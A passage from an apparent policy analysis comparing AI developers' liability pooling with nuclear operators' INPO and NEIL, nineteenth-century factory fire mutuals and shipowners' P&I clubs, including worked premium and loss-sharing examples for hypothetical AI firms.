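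The list of companies that paid for INPO also fits badly with Devanney's explanation. By March 1980, 54 of about 64 eligible companies had contributed to a first budget of $11 million, and none had refused. The contributors included companies that were still building their plants. Price-Anderson charged retrospective premiums only on licensed reactors, so a company without one would have owed nothing for another operator's accident. It had more to fear from the government halting reactor licensing.

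### The most the pool could charge

In 1979 an owner could owe the pool at most $5 million per reactor for an accident at another company's plant. Several other sums were much larger.

| Cost to a reactor owner | Amount |
|---|---|
| Largest payment to the pool for another operator's accident, 1979 | $5 million per reactor |
| Estimated premium for insurance against a long shutdown, 1980 | $1.7 million per reactor each year |
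| What that insurance would pay while a reactor was closed | $2 million a week at first |
| Shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant, 1987 to 1989 | about $250 million |
| Cleanup at Three Mile Island | $973 million |

The $2 million a week gives a rough idea of what a closed reactor cost its owner in replacement electricity. If the government had responded to another accident by closing every reactor for six months, each would have cost its owner about $52 million, ten times the largest payment to the pool.

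Reactor operators had reason to fear being shut down. The oil spill commission concluded that neither the public nor the government would let nuclear plants operate if they had many accidents, and that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the industry from expanding in the United States for more than three decades. The commission also quotes Joseph Rees, author of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book-length study of INPO, who found that before the accident each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". The liability pool already existed then and had not changed that behavior.

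Devanney's explanation fits later years better. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum contribution to $63 million per reactor, so the pool gave owners more reason to keep INPO going than it had given them to start it.

Operators also worried about federal regulation. At the March 1980 meeting, Lee complained that the NRC's orders and bulletins were taking up the industry's limited supply of qualified people. By one estimate, a plan the agency was considering would take 13,000 person-years to carry out. Lee hoped that the NRC would one day accept INPO's certification as it already accepted an engineering society's code for building equipment. John Ahearne, the NRC's chairman, answered that the law required the agency to do its own work until it formally found that another mechanism met the requirements. Operators had reason to think that good private inspections might eventually spare them some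 federal ones.

Peter Bradford, another commissioner, warned that self-regulating industry groups sometimes protect "the lowest common denominator". INPO responded by using the best performance it found at any plant as its benchmark, rather than a minimum that every plant could already meet.

### The insurer came second

A utility that loses a reactor has to buy electricity elsewhere, and the operators created NEIL to cover part of that cost. They expected it to start in spring 1980, a few months after INPO. NEIL would pay nothing for the first six months after a nuclear accident, then $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for a second year, or about $156 million in all. Bradford compared the six-month wait to a $200,000 deductible on $300,000 of car insurance. The wait left each owner to bear a heavy loss itself, much as Friedman's exhaustion threshold would for an AI developer.

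A representative of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) told the commissioners that INPO "came first and then the insurance tied second", and that it was not formed to carry out inspections for an insurer. But Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) could charge its members a retrospective premium after an accident, and the same speaker said this made him want to be sure "my colleagues are just as good as I am".

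Sharing costs therefore gave operators an interest in one another's plants, as the economic theory of peer monitoring predicts. But the remark referred to a payment to NEIL, which covered its members' own losses, rather than to the Price-Anderson pool. It therefore supports Trout's proposal for a mutual insurer more than Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, and neither proposal covers the kind of losses NEIL insured.

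The operators originally meant to make INPO's approval a condition of insurance, but their lawyers warned that this might break competition law. NEIL's first policies therefore did not require INPO membership. Lee thought utilities would follow INPO's recommendations anyway, partly because the regulator's reaction would affect their ability to raise money.

By 2011 NEIL and INPO were much more closely tied. The oil spill commission reported that NEIL required its policyholders to be active members of INPO, or to tell NEIL that they had left and show how they would arrange equivalent oversight. No company had ever tried this, and if one had, NEIL's board would quickly have discussed cancelling its cover. According to a description of INPO in the NRC's files, every company legally authorized to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member continuously since the institute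 began.

Insurance therefore better explains why operators find it hard to leave INPO than why they created it. An AI mutual could likewise make it hard for developers to leave a safety body, but they would first need a reason to create one.

### How INPO inspects a plant

Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's first president, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the US Navy's first nuclear submarine, and had helped set up the Navy's formal inspection teams. He wanted each INPO team to include at least one or two engineers on loan from the operators. These engineers knew how plants worked, and they would return to their employers having seen what other companies did well and badly.

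The oil spill commission describes INPO inspection teams of about 20 people by 2011. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for a single inspection and could not come from the company being inspected. INPO visited each site every two years. A team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site watching maintenance, training and simulator exercises, and one or two weeks writing and reviewing its findings. INPO matched industry salaries. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or roughly $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors then running.

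INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of plants got a 1, another 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operating companies in a private room and read out every plant's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and those with poor grades usually described what they were doing about them. At a later dinner for the whole conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Companies also lent people to the weaker plants. One chief executive said the meeting got the industry's whole top level "focused on the poor performer".

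In 1980 Wilkinson expected INPO's findings to become public, and Lee told the NRC that every utility he had asked was willing to publish its own. But by 2011 only the companies' chief executives and site managers received the results. Other operators received the lessons through a private website, without the plant's name. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants, but the public saw none of this. Secrecy probably made executives more candid with one another, but it also prevented outsiders from judging whether INPO's inspections were strict or lenient.

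### What it took to change Peach Bottom

Rees describes the case that established INPO's authority. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO thought the company's response was inadequate, so it scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent more letters. A chronology by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert quotes one letter, in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". The chronology lists 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance.

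On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant, calling its continued operation an immediate threat to public health and safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989), three of the four people responsible for the control room had slept at the same time at least twice, and several operators had once gathered around a computer to play video games. The NRC proposed a record fine of $1.25 million for the company and, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, fines of $500 to $1,000 each for 33 of the 36 licensed operators.

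The company needed the NRC's permission to restart. It submitted a recovery plan, which a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. In January 1988 Pate strongly criticised the plan and the company's management. INPO also took the exceptional step of showing the company's board and the NRC the warnings that managers had ignored, as Trout notes from Rees's account. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs. The NRC voted to let the plant restart in April 1989.

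INPO privately pressed the company that ran Peach Bottom for more than two years, but the managers stayed until the regulator had closed the plant and INPO had shared its criticism with people who could act on it. The oil spill commission nevertheless presents the episode as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had real power. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of the fine, far more than the pool could then have charged it. In the commission's account, neither the pool nor NEIL had any part in the outcome.

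### Why the operators listened

Gunningham and Rees (1997) argue in *Industry self-regulation* that industries can regulate themselves in some settings. They say economists have largely ignored this because economists study individuals rather than groups. They pay particular attention to an industry's shared sense of what its members ought to do, which they call industrial morality, and to outside pressure, including from the state.

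Trout draws three conditions from their work for the nuclear industry: peer pressure, public trust so fragile that one company's failure could destroy it for everyone, and a constant threat of regulatory action. The second closely resembles the informal liability that he and his colleagues see among AI developers. Rees likewise wrote that the industry united against a "mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

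At Peach Bottom, these conditions supported each other. Executives cared what their peers thought and knew that INPO could go to the regulator. Without the NRC, Philadelphia Electric's managers could probably have ignored INPO's letters for longer. INPO also helped the NRC judge the recovery plan by drawing on people who ran plants themselves.

### How much safer the plants became

US reactors performed far better after INPO began. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, gave the oil spill commission in August 2010. A typical reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum annual output in the 1980s and about 91 percent by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. Workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. About 13,000 people had taken part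 in the inspections.

An independent study, *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), also found improvement. It used a statistical model of how long reactors ran before an unplanned outage, and found that the risk of such outages fell after Three Mile Island. Most of them begin with a sudden shutdown, which strains the reactor's equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident.

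These figures do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no US reactors without INPO to compare against, and the NRC tightened its rules for all operators in the same years. Regulation seems to have had an effect of its own, since reactors whose operating licence reviews took longer went on to have fewer reportable safety events, about 0.4 percent fewer for every 1 percent of extra review time.

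Owners also had private reasons to run their plants better. From the late 1990s, many states stopped setting electricity prices, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that earned money only by selling power. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors before and after the sales with reactors that were not sold. She found that safety improved and output rose, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Later researchers corrected problems in the data on reactor incidents and found much smaller effects, which were not significant for the years before 2008. Economists have also linked deregulation and mergers among owners to a 10 percent rise in operating efficiency, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down.

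INPO, the NRC and the liability pool covered the reactors in both of Hausman's groups, so any difference between the groups must have come from something else, most likely the owners' incentives. An idle reactor earns nothing, and many of the failures that shut a reactor down are also dangerous. This overlap between profit and safety may explain a good part of the safety gains that people credit to mutual inspection.

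Safety overlaps less with reliability and profit for AI developers than for reactor operators, because a model that helps people plan attacks could be reliable and profitable until one of the attacks succeeded.

### A top grade for Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had seeped through cracks and evaporated, leaving boric acid that corroded the metal. The NRC reports fines of more than $5 million and $28 million. According to Lochbaum's *Rapid Regulator Response* (2016), the agency reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island.

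INPO had given Davis-Besse a 1, its highest grade, according to a course paper published by MIT OpenCourseWare. The paper concludes that INPO's evaluation programme was ineffective because it had missed deep problems in the plant's management and safety culture. One plant is limited evidence for that conclusion, but the grades are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how many other top-rated plants had similar problems.

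The regulator, the NRC, did no better. Lochbaum points out that on the day it reported how serious the corrosion was, the NRC also announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's best-performing plants. GAO (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the NRC had inspected the plant less because it saw the owner as a good performer. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, the NRC's inspector at the plant received a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid.

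INPO and the NRC had agreed about Davis-Besse for years. In 1994, after the consumer group Public Citizen published a report on INPO's evaluations, the NRC compared its own assessments of the plant with INPO's and found them "in substantial agreement". A second inspector gives the public little extra protection if it makes the same mistake as the first. An NRC task force later found that the industry and the agency had both failed to review the lessons of earlier problems at other plants.

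Peers can recognise dangers that outsiders would miss, but they may also share the assumptions that let a danger grow. If every frontier developer trusted the same method for testing whether a model was deceptive, engineers lent to another developer would probably pass the same flawed models as their hosts. The remedy is to include inspectors with different training. Higher financial stakes would not have helped much at Davis-Besse, where the other owners already faced a possible retrospective premium of more than $80 million per reactor, but their inspectors still missed the corrosion.

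### What the operators had that AI developers lack

In 1979 most US electricity companies were regulated monopolies, each serving its own area at prices regulators approved, so Duke Power could show Boston Edison a better maintenance routine without losing customers. Wilkinson saw spreading such ideas as one of INPO's main uses. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, sell similar products to the same customers, and an engineer whom Alder lent to inspect Birch would return knowing Birch's methods. INPO keeps a company's own staff off the team that inspects it. A similar body for AI might have to worry more about inspectors from the company's competitors.

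INPO survived the arrival of competition in electricity, and no operator left when half the reactors changed hands. But it had been running for nearly two decades by then, and reactor owners don't win customers with secret reactor designs. AI developers would be competing from the start, and mainly on the systems that inspectors had to examine.

Oil companies are a closer comparison for AI developers than nuclear operators are. The oil spill commission wanted the oil companies to create their own safety institute but warned against copying INPO exactly, because nuclear plants use a few known designs at a limited number of fixed sites, whereas drilling companies work in many places with changing equipment. Michael Bromwich, the official in charge of regulating offshore drilling, warned that companies might resist inspections that could reveal proprietary technology to competitors. Both problems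 are more severe for AI developers. INPO could work out the best way to run a plant and then teach it for years, but if AI developers were inspected every two years, as nuclear plants are, they could release several generations of models between visits.

The operators were also subject to the NRC, which could close a plant and keep it closed. At Peach Bottom, INPO's criticism mattered partly because the company could not restart without NRC approval. No US agency issues operating licences for AI models. SAFA's founders face a threat of regulation, as INPO's did, but SAFA would have no agency to turn to when a member ignored its warnings unless the government agreed in advance to act on them.

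## What factory mutuals and shipowners' clubs show

An insurer can enforce its warnings by refusing to renew a policy, without waiting for a regulator to act. New England mill owners founded a mutual on that basis in 1835, and British shipowners began forming mutual clubs in 1855. Both kinds of mutual still exist. The shipowners' clubs pay for harm to outsiders, as an AI pool would, whereas the mill owners insured their own buildings.

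### Mill owners who turned away bad mills

Zachariah Allen altered his Rhode Island textile mill to reduce the danger of fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused. Allen then recruited other owners who shared his views on preventing fires, and they formed a mutual to insure only well-protected factories and return any premiums left at the end of each policy. FM, the insurer that grew out of this mutual, tells the story on its web page *our history*.

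According to the article *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, one mutual could not cover the loss of a whole factory, so Allen founded a second in 1848 and helped start others. Large mills split their insurance among several mutuals.

Edward Atkinson ran one of the later mutuals, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, from 1878. Atkinson (1900) explains in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* that the managers judged both the mill and the people in charge of it before accepting a member. The member then paid a deposit, which the early mutuals set at three-quarters of what ordinary insurers charged for the same property. The mutual paid fire losses and its own expenses from the deposits and returned the rest as a dividend. If the deposits ran short, it could charge each member up to five times the deposit in addition. An owner who neglected precautions lost the policy and, at the early rates, would have had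 to pay an ordinary insurer about a third more.

The power to charge members extra mattered a great deal at first. By the end of 1851 the Boston company had 110 members and $33,320 in deposits, and it would insure a single mill for up to $30,000. One total loss would have used up nearly all the deposits. A charge of five times the deposits would have raised another $167,000, enough to cover five more such fires. By 1878 the company was collecting $366,000 a year and risking at most $80,000 on one mill. Atkinson thought a mutual was safe once its yearly premiums reached three or four times its largest single risk. None of the associated mutuals had to charge its members extra between 1850 and 1900.

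Fire insurance can make owners careless, but a mill owner had a lot to lose that the policy didn't cover. Atkinson thought a fire often did more harm by interrupting a profitable business than by damaging property. A careful owner kept the mill running and also got a larger dividend when the other members were careful too.

### Lanterns, oil and sprinklers

Inspection was casual when Atkinson took over. The president or secretary of a mutual visited each mill about once a year, usually a few weeks before the policy ran out. Atkinson cancelled many policies on mills he could not bring up to standard, and the mutuals began sharing the cost of joint inspectors, who visited every quarter. Joint inspection kept each insurer from leaving the checking to the others.

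Atkinson sorted the company's past losses into ten classes of property. Fires had consumed more than 60 percent of the premiums in one class and only 10 percent in another. The company raised rates and required better protection where the losses were heaviest. But Atkinson distrusted statistics used alone, because one large fire could distort the average of a small class for years.

The records of past fires were more useful for finding causes. Broken lanterns had started so many fires that Atkinson had every type in use examined, and found none safe. Developing a cheap, safe one with a manufacturer took five years. Several roofs had burned because rats built nests out of oily rags, which can catch fire by themselves.

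Another fire began at an overheated bearing and spread from loom to loom. The lubricating oil turned out to lose 24 percent of its weight or volume in ten hours at 140 degrees, filling the air with flammable vapour. Atkinson told the makers of such oils that he would warn every member against buying them. The makers threatened to sue, but then changed how they distilled the oil.

In the same investigation he asked nearly 100 cotton mills what they paid for oil and how much they used. The mills were in the same business and might not have wanted one another to know, so he printed the figures without names and gave each mill a key to its own line. Prices ranged from 29 cents to $1.05 a gallon, with no apparent relation to how much oil a mill needed. Several members told him that they saved more on oil over the next two years than they paid for insurance. An AI mutual could collect security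 incidents or test results in the same way, but with only five or six members, each would probably guess whose figures were whose.

Automatic sprinklers existed in 1878, but the mutuals had largely ignored them. Atkinson concluded that mills were growing so large, and running so fast, that the whole system would fail without sprinklers. He told his fellow insurers that sprinklers must become a condition of cover, whatever they cost. Some doubted sprinklers would work, and two opposed him outright. More than half the installation was complete in ten years and all of it in twenty. Sprinklers cost about 1 percent of the property's value on average, and pumps, pipes and hydrants cost up to another 1.5 percent.

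Between 1850 and 1900 the Boston company paid out $4.02 million for 1,927 fires, or 16.5 cents for every $100 it had insured. The 130 fires that cost it $5,000 or more accounted for about 95 percent of the money paid out. Atkinson calculated that full sprinkler protection would have saved at least 4 cents per $100, and he expected future losses to average 10 cents or less.

These are an insurer's figures about its own methods, and some of the low losses must come from turning bad mills away. But there is evidence for sprinklers besides Atkinson's account. FM's *‘Officially Amazing’* cites the National Fire Protection Association, which found that between 2017 and 2021, 94 percent of fires in US buildings with sprinklers stayed within the room where they began, compared with 70 percent in buildings without automatic systems. Buildings with sprinklers are probably safer in other ways, which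 would explain some of the gap.

Atkinson would not extend the scheme to crowded city centres, because an owner there might have a dangerous neighbour "over whom he has no control". Earlier experience supports his view. According to the historian Dalit Baranoff, householders in Charleston formed the first American fire mutual in 1735, and a single major fire put it out of business in 1741. Mills usually stood apart, and in fifty years only five fires spread from one insured building to another and did considerable damage there.

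The 42 factory mutuals gradually merged into three by 1987, and those three formed FM in 1999. FM now insures a quarter of the Fortune 500. In April 2026, it announced a credit of about $1.5 billion to its members, the modern form of Allen's returned premium (FM, 2026). Members get 10 to 20 percent, depending on how long they have stayed. In 2025, they carried out more than 48,000 of FM's recommendations for preventing losses.

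FM also sells cover for data centres, according to its *Progress Through Partnership*, so a frontier developer could join a descendant of Allen's mutual today. FM's engineers would help the developer avoid a fire, but they would have no reason to care about harm its models did to anyone else.

### Shipowners who pay for harm to others

Shipowners' mutuals are called protection and indemnity clubs, or P&I clubs. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) traces them to a British law of 1854 that exposed shipowners to claims for injured crew, passengers' safety and damage to other people's property. Ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover such large and unpredictable claims, so shipowners formed the first club in 1855. The twelve clubs in today's International Group insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

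Each club insures its own members, but the twelve clubs share large claims and jointly buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) sets out who pays for a single claim.

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs together |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Reinsurers, in three layers |
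| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate policy that the clubs buy jointly |

If a ship did $300 million of damage, the owner's club would pay $10 million, the twelve clubs would share $90 million, and reinsurers would pay $200 million. An equal split of the $90 million would be $7.5 million per club, but the actual shares differ, and the Group's own reinsurer, Hydra, covers part of the pool above $30 million. The clubs have agreed to share losses that exceed the reinsurance, up to a final limit that Afroze puts at about $9 billion for the 2025–26 policy year.

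Some risks have lower limits. Skuld's *Renewal Update 2 policy year 2026/27* gives limits of $1 billion for oil pollution and $3 billion for passengers and crew combined. Gard lists malicious cyber attacks and pandemics separately, with unrestricted reinsurance only for the first $650 million above the pool. War reinsurers have excluded the waters affected by the war between Russia and Ukraine, so the clubs buy a separate $125 million policy. All these dangers could strike many ships in the same period, and an AI pool's reinsurers would probably also restrict cover for a flaw common to several models.

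The clubs charge their members premiums known as calls. If a year's claims turn out worse than expected, a club can make a supplementary call on everyone who was a member that year. A shipowner who leaves can settle this obligation in advance by paying a release call. For the 2024–25 policy year, West P&I set its release call at 15 percent of the member's estimated total call, so an owner with an estimated total call of $1 million would pay $150,000 to leave and owe nothing more. A developer might want to leave an AI pool when a rival began to look dangerous, and a similar rule would make it pay toward claims from the years it was a member.

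Reinsurance rates depend on the type of ship, and the Group adjusts them according to each type's past claims. For 2026 the rate for container ships rose 15 percent to about $1.02 per gross ton, while the rate for tankers carrying crude and other persistent oils fell 8 percent to about 58 cents. The owner of a 100,000-ton container ship will pay about $102,000, some $13,000 more than the year before, even if the ship has never had an accident. Like a formula based on computing power, this system makes the riskier class of business more expensive but does little to reward a careful owner.

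The individual clubs do more of that work. Afroze reports that they inspect ships and advise on safety, and that members must train their crews and meet safety and environmental requirements. A club can raise the fees of an owner who doesn't meet them, or refuse cover. In its *2026/27* (2026) circular, the London P&I Club reminds members to do their best to follow its recommendations about particular cargoes and trades. Refusal is a severe penalty because many countries require ships to carry this insurance. A shipowner without cover may be unable to trade even if no official has inspected the ship, whereas INPO needed the NRC to keep the Peach Bottom plant closed.

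The owner of a badly run ship could still look for a more lenient club. But each club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, which discourages it from admitting bad owners, much as Friedman's exhaustion threshold is meant to discourage recklessness. The other clubs also have an interest in each club's standards, since they help pay for larger claims. European competition authorities have examined the terms in the clubs' agreement on how they deal with one another.

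Afroze credits the clubs with substantial improvements in safety at sea. That is plausible, but ships, navigation and maritime law all changed over the same 170 years, and nearly every large shipowner belongs to a club, leaving few non-members to compare them with. INPO's record has the same weakness. The clubs are much better evidence that competing companies can keep paying for damage they cause to outsiders as a group. Their members have paid one another's claims for generations, whereas no reactor owner has ever paid into the Price-Anderson pool.

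### A club for companies that use AI

Afroze wants to copy the clubs for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, with separate pools for financial services, healthcare and human resources. Both the companies that sell AI systems and the organisations that use them would belong, and membership would be compulsory above certain thresholds. One suggested threshold is using AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Compulsory membership would prevent careful companies from staying out and leaving only the riskiest ones in the pools.

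A published formula would set each member's payments according to how many people its systems affected and how well it managed the risk. Regular audits for bias and human oversight would reduce the bill. The pool could suspend the cover of a member that fell short until it corrected the problem. Elected members would sit on each pool's board, but professional managers would run the pool from day to day and help members with testing and security.

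Victims would claim from the pool without having to prove whose fault the harm was. The pool would pay them and recover the money from any member that had been negligent or had broken the pool's rules. For example, a hospital that ignored a requirement for a doctor to check an AI system's diagnoses would have to repay the pool. This gets money to victims sooner and keeps most of the deterrent effect of liability, as long as the member can afford to repay.

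Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim. The three pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurance would cover anything above $500 million. Sharing works best if hospitals and banks don't have bad years at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of AI deployments depend on only three model providers, so a defect in one model could produce claims in all three sectors at once.

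Afroze compares shipping with AI partly because both involve rare but catastrophic losses, but the losses that AI pools would mostly handle look different. One of Afroze's examples is SafeRent Solutions, which paid $2.3 million to settle claims that its software discriminated against people seeking housing. Claims of that size would be common enough for a pool's managers to learn which practices cause trouble. Another example is the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which did not involve AI but caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, about three times what the shipping clubs' reinsurance would pay for one claim.

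The proposal is therefore stronger for hospitals and banks than for frontier developers. Developers might belong to such pools as vendors and would learn something from the claims, but a bank's insurance pool has no obvious reason to examine a model before its release.

### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

Mill owners profited directly from preventing fires in their own mills. A frontier developer benefits in the same way only from preventing its own losses, such as stolen model weights or a data centre outage. For harm to outsiders, it is closer to a shipowner, and the clubs show that a mutual can cover such harm. But an accident that injures outsiders often damages the ship too, so a shipowner has a reason to avoid it even with full liability insurance. Friedman also cites large US law firms that insure one another, but they are a weaker precedent because most malpractice claims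 come from clients who chose the firm.

The mutuals also had a steady supply of accidents to learn from. The Boston company had about 39 fires a year, and the shipping clubs have enough large claims to notice good and bad periods. Wells (2025) reports in *IG P&I tweaks GXL structure for 2026/27 as pool claims activity shifts* that claims on the pool were low in the 2022–23 and 2023–24 policy years and higher in the next two. Ordinary claims against AI companies are becoming common too. Trout and colleagues describe a progression from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. But there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

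AI also changes quickly. Trout and colleagues find that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so records of past losses soon go out of date. Atkinson faced a milder version of this problem when mills began to install electric light. The first systems had bare wires and caused frequent fires, none very costly. His experts soon wrote wiring rules and kept extending them, and by 1900 the company had had no considerable loss it could attribute to electricity.

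The mutual learned so fast because bad wiring usually caused small fires first. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may have given AI developers a similar warning by exposing weak containment before it led to something worse. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not cause a smaller incident first.

Mill inspectors also knew what to look for. Atkinson and his chief inspector once separately graded every property the company insured on a scale of one to five. They differed by two points on one property and by one point on fewer than ten others. Atkinson relied on the inspectors' reports, and the chief inspector on his detailed memory of the mills he supervised. The danger of fire was plain enough for two people using different methods to give almost identical grades. Frontier developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a mutual would have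 to agree on a common scale before it could charge one member more than another.

Investigators could usually find where a factory fire had started or which ships had collided. But responsibility for harm by an AI agent may lie with the developer, the company that supplied the agent's data, the customer who deployed it or an attacker who misused it. Afroze's pools would usually include both the customer and the vendor, so they would partly avoid this problem by paying victims first and dividing the blame later. A pool of developers alone would have to decide whether it was responsible for the harm.

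Losses also have to be small compared with the pool. If six developers each bought the $2 billion of cover Trout proposes, at the 6 to 10 percent he thinks ordinary insurers might charge, a mutual would collect $720 million to $1.2 billion a year, less than one full claim. Atkinson's rule would require $6 billion to $8 billion. Even the Boston company's first deposits slightly exceeded its largest risk.

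The right to charge members five times their premium would close much of the gap. The six developers could then have to pay a combined maximum of $4.3 billion to $7.2 billion, enough for two or three full claims. A mutual of this kind could probably cover accidents in the low billions on terms that mill owners accepted in 1850. Birch's hypothetical $100 billion blackout would cost about thirty times what the shipowners' reinsurance would pay for one claim.

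The number of members affects a mutual's ability to discipline them as well as its finances. A mutual with 110 mills could expel a careless one and lose little premium income. If a mutual with six developers expelled one, it would lose about a sixth of its income and perhaps some of its best engineers. The expelled developer could go on releasing models unless the law required it to have cover. Many countries require shipowners to have cover, but no US law yet requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophe.

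## Tying peer ratings to premiums and legal standing

A mutual with only six members would struggle to expel one, so it would need a milder penalty for a careless developer, most obviously a higher premium. Legislators could also give careful developers some protection in court. Both approaches require someone to rate each company's safety and others to act on the rating. Nuclear insurers have rated reactors for decades, but apparently without relying on the grades that INPO gives its members in private.

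### How insurers price a reactor

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) first bases a site's liability premium on factors the owner can't easily change. According to Arceneaux and colleagues' draft for the NRC, these include the reactor's type, size and containment, and the people and property nearby. Size and location usually affect the premium most. ANI then compares the plant's operating history, such as its radioactive releases and its record with the regulator, with that of all the other reactors it insures, and gives a credit or adds a charge based on the result.

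ANI's engineers inspect plants partly to get information for setting premiums, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, and their visits supplement those of the NRC and INPO. The resulting Engineering Rating Factor can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout, citing a 2022 dissertation by John Gudgel, reports that the factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from INPO. ANI's engineers therefore seem to judge plants much as the industry's own inspectors do.

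NEIL, the operators' mutual, expects its members to belong to INPO, but it is less clear whether their premiums depend on their INPO grades. Aon's *U.S. Power Industry Update* (2018), an insurance broker's newsletter, describes credits for accepting a larger deductible and for renewing, as well as distributions to policyholders. It doesn't mention INPO's grades, though a short newsletter could easily leave them out. NEIL also has its own loss-prevention department with a panel of nuclear engineers, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*.

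NEIL, the operators' mutual, also has money at stake when a plant harms outsiders. In 2019 ANI passed 27.1 percent of its liability exposure to NEIL, so NEIL would have paid about $122 million of a claim for $450 million, the limit at the time.

The NRC has mostly kept INPO's judgments apart from its own. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO's role as complementary to the agency's but "separate and distinct" from it. The main exception is training, where the NRC decided in 1985 to rely on INPO's accreditation of operators' programmes instead of writing a rule. In 1990, the federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC issued a training rule in 1993 and has accepted INPO accreditation as a way of meeting it, so INPO's judgment has legal weight, but only under a rule that the agency controls.

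### What a better grade is worth

The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC. If ANI multiplied this by 1.2 for a poorly rated plant and by 0.9 for a well-rated one (the factors are invented), the premiums would be about $1.3 million and $1.0 million.

| | Poorly rated | Well rated |
|---|---|---|
| Base premium | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
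| Rating factor | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Yearly premium | $1.32 million | $990,000 |

An owner who moved from the first column to the second would save $330,000 a year. If the necessary work cost $5 million and lasted 20 years, it would cost $250,000 a year before interest, which the saving would cover. If the work cost $10 million, the saving would cover only two-thirds of it.

The net saving would be smaller, because ANI returns much of what it collects. It holds about three-quarters of each premium in reserve for ten years, then refunds part of it depending on the whole industry's claims. For 2008, refunds came to 70 percent of the entire premium. If each owner's refund is proportional to what it paid, an owner who saved $330,000 would give up a refund of $231,000 ten years later. Ignoring interest, the net saving would be $99,000 a year, too little for even the $5 million project to pay for itself.

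The refund also ties each owner's costs to the others' claims. Owners got back 92 percent of the reserved part of their 2008 premiums but only about 22 percent of the reserved part for 1989. On a $1.1 million premium, the refund would be about $762,000 at the 2008 rate and about $177,000 at the 1989 rate. That gap is larger than the $330,000 difference between a good rating and a bad one in the example. The refund gives owners a shared interest in avoiding claims, although no single owner can do much to change the total.

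In 1980, NEIL's first policies valued a long shutdown at $2 million a week. Both sums are small by comparison, and the $330,000 would have covered little more than a day.

An AI developer would have more to gain from a good rating. If Birch bought the $2 billion of cover that Trout proposes at 8 percent of the limit, its base premium would be $160 million. The same factors would raise that to $192 million for a poor rating or lower it to $144 million for a good one. The $48 million difference would pay for a good deal of extra security and monitoring, but Birch would not delay a model for a month to save that amount if the delay cost it $300 million in profit. To make Birch delay, the mutual would have to refuse it cover, and the law would have to make cover compulsory.

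Ratings could also improve Friedman's formula for dividing a catastrophic loss, which is based mostly on firm size. If a good rating multiplied Alder's share by 0.9 and all the shares were then rescaled to cover the full loss, Alder would owe $41.9 billion for Birch's blackout instead of $44 billion. Cedar and Damson would pay the difference. But if the yearly chance of the blackout were 1 in 1,000, the rating would be worth only about $2.1 million a year to Alder, a much weaker signal than an annual premium gives.

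### Why operators are frank with INPO

When a rating affects what a company pays, it also affects how candid the company's staff are with inspectors. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and to harsh but private reviews, rather than to penalties or public embarrassment. Under this model, an operator that admits a fault risks little more than discomfort in front of its peers.

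The oil spill commission considered a more open system. Its co-chair, Bill Reilly, suggested that a body like INPO could evaluate drilling projects and share the results with insurers and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). Insurers could then charge the riskiest drillers more. But a driller would know that anything it told the inspectors might raise its premium or start an investigation.

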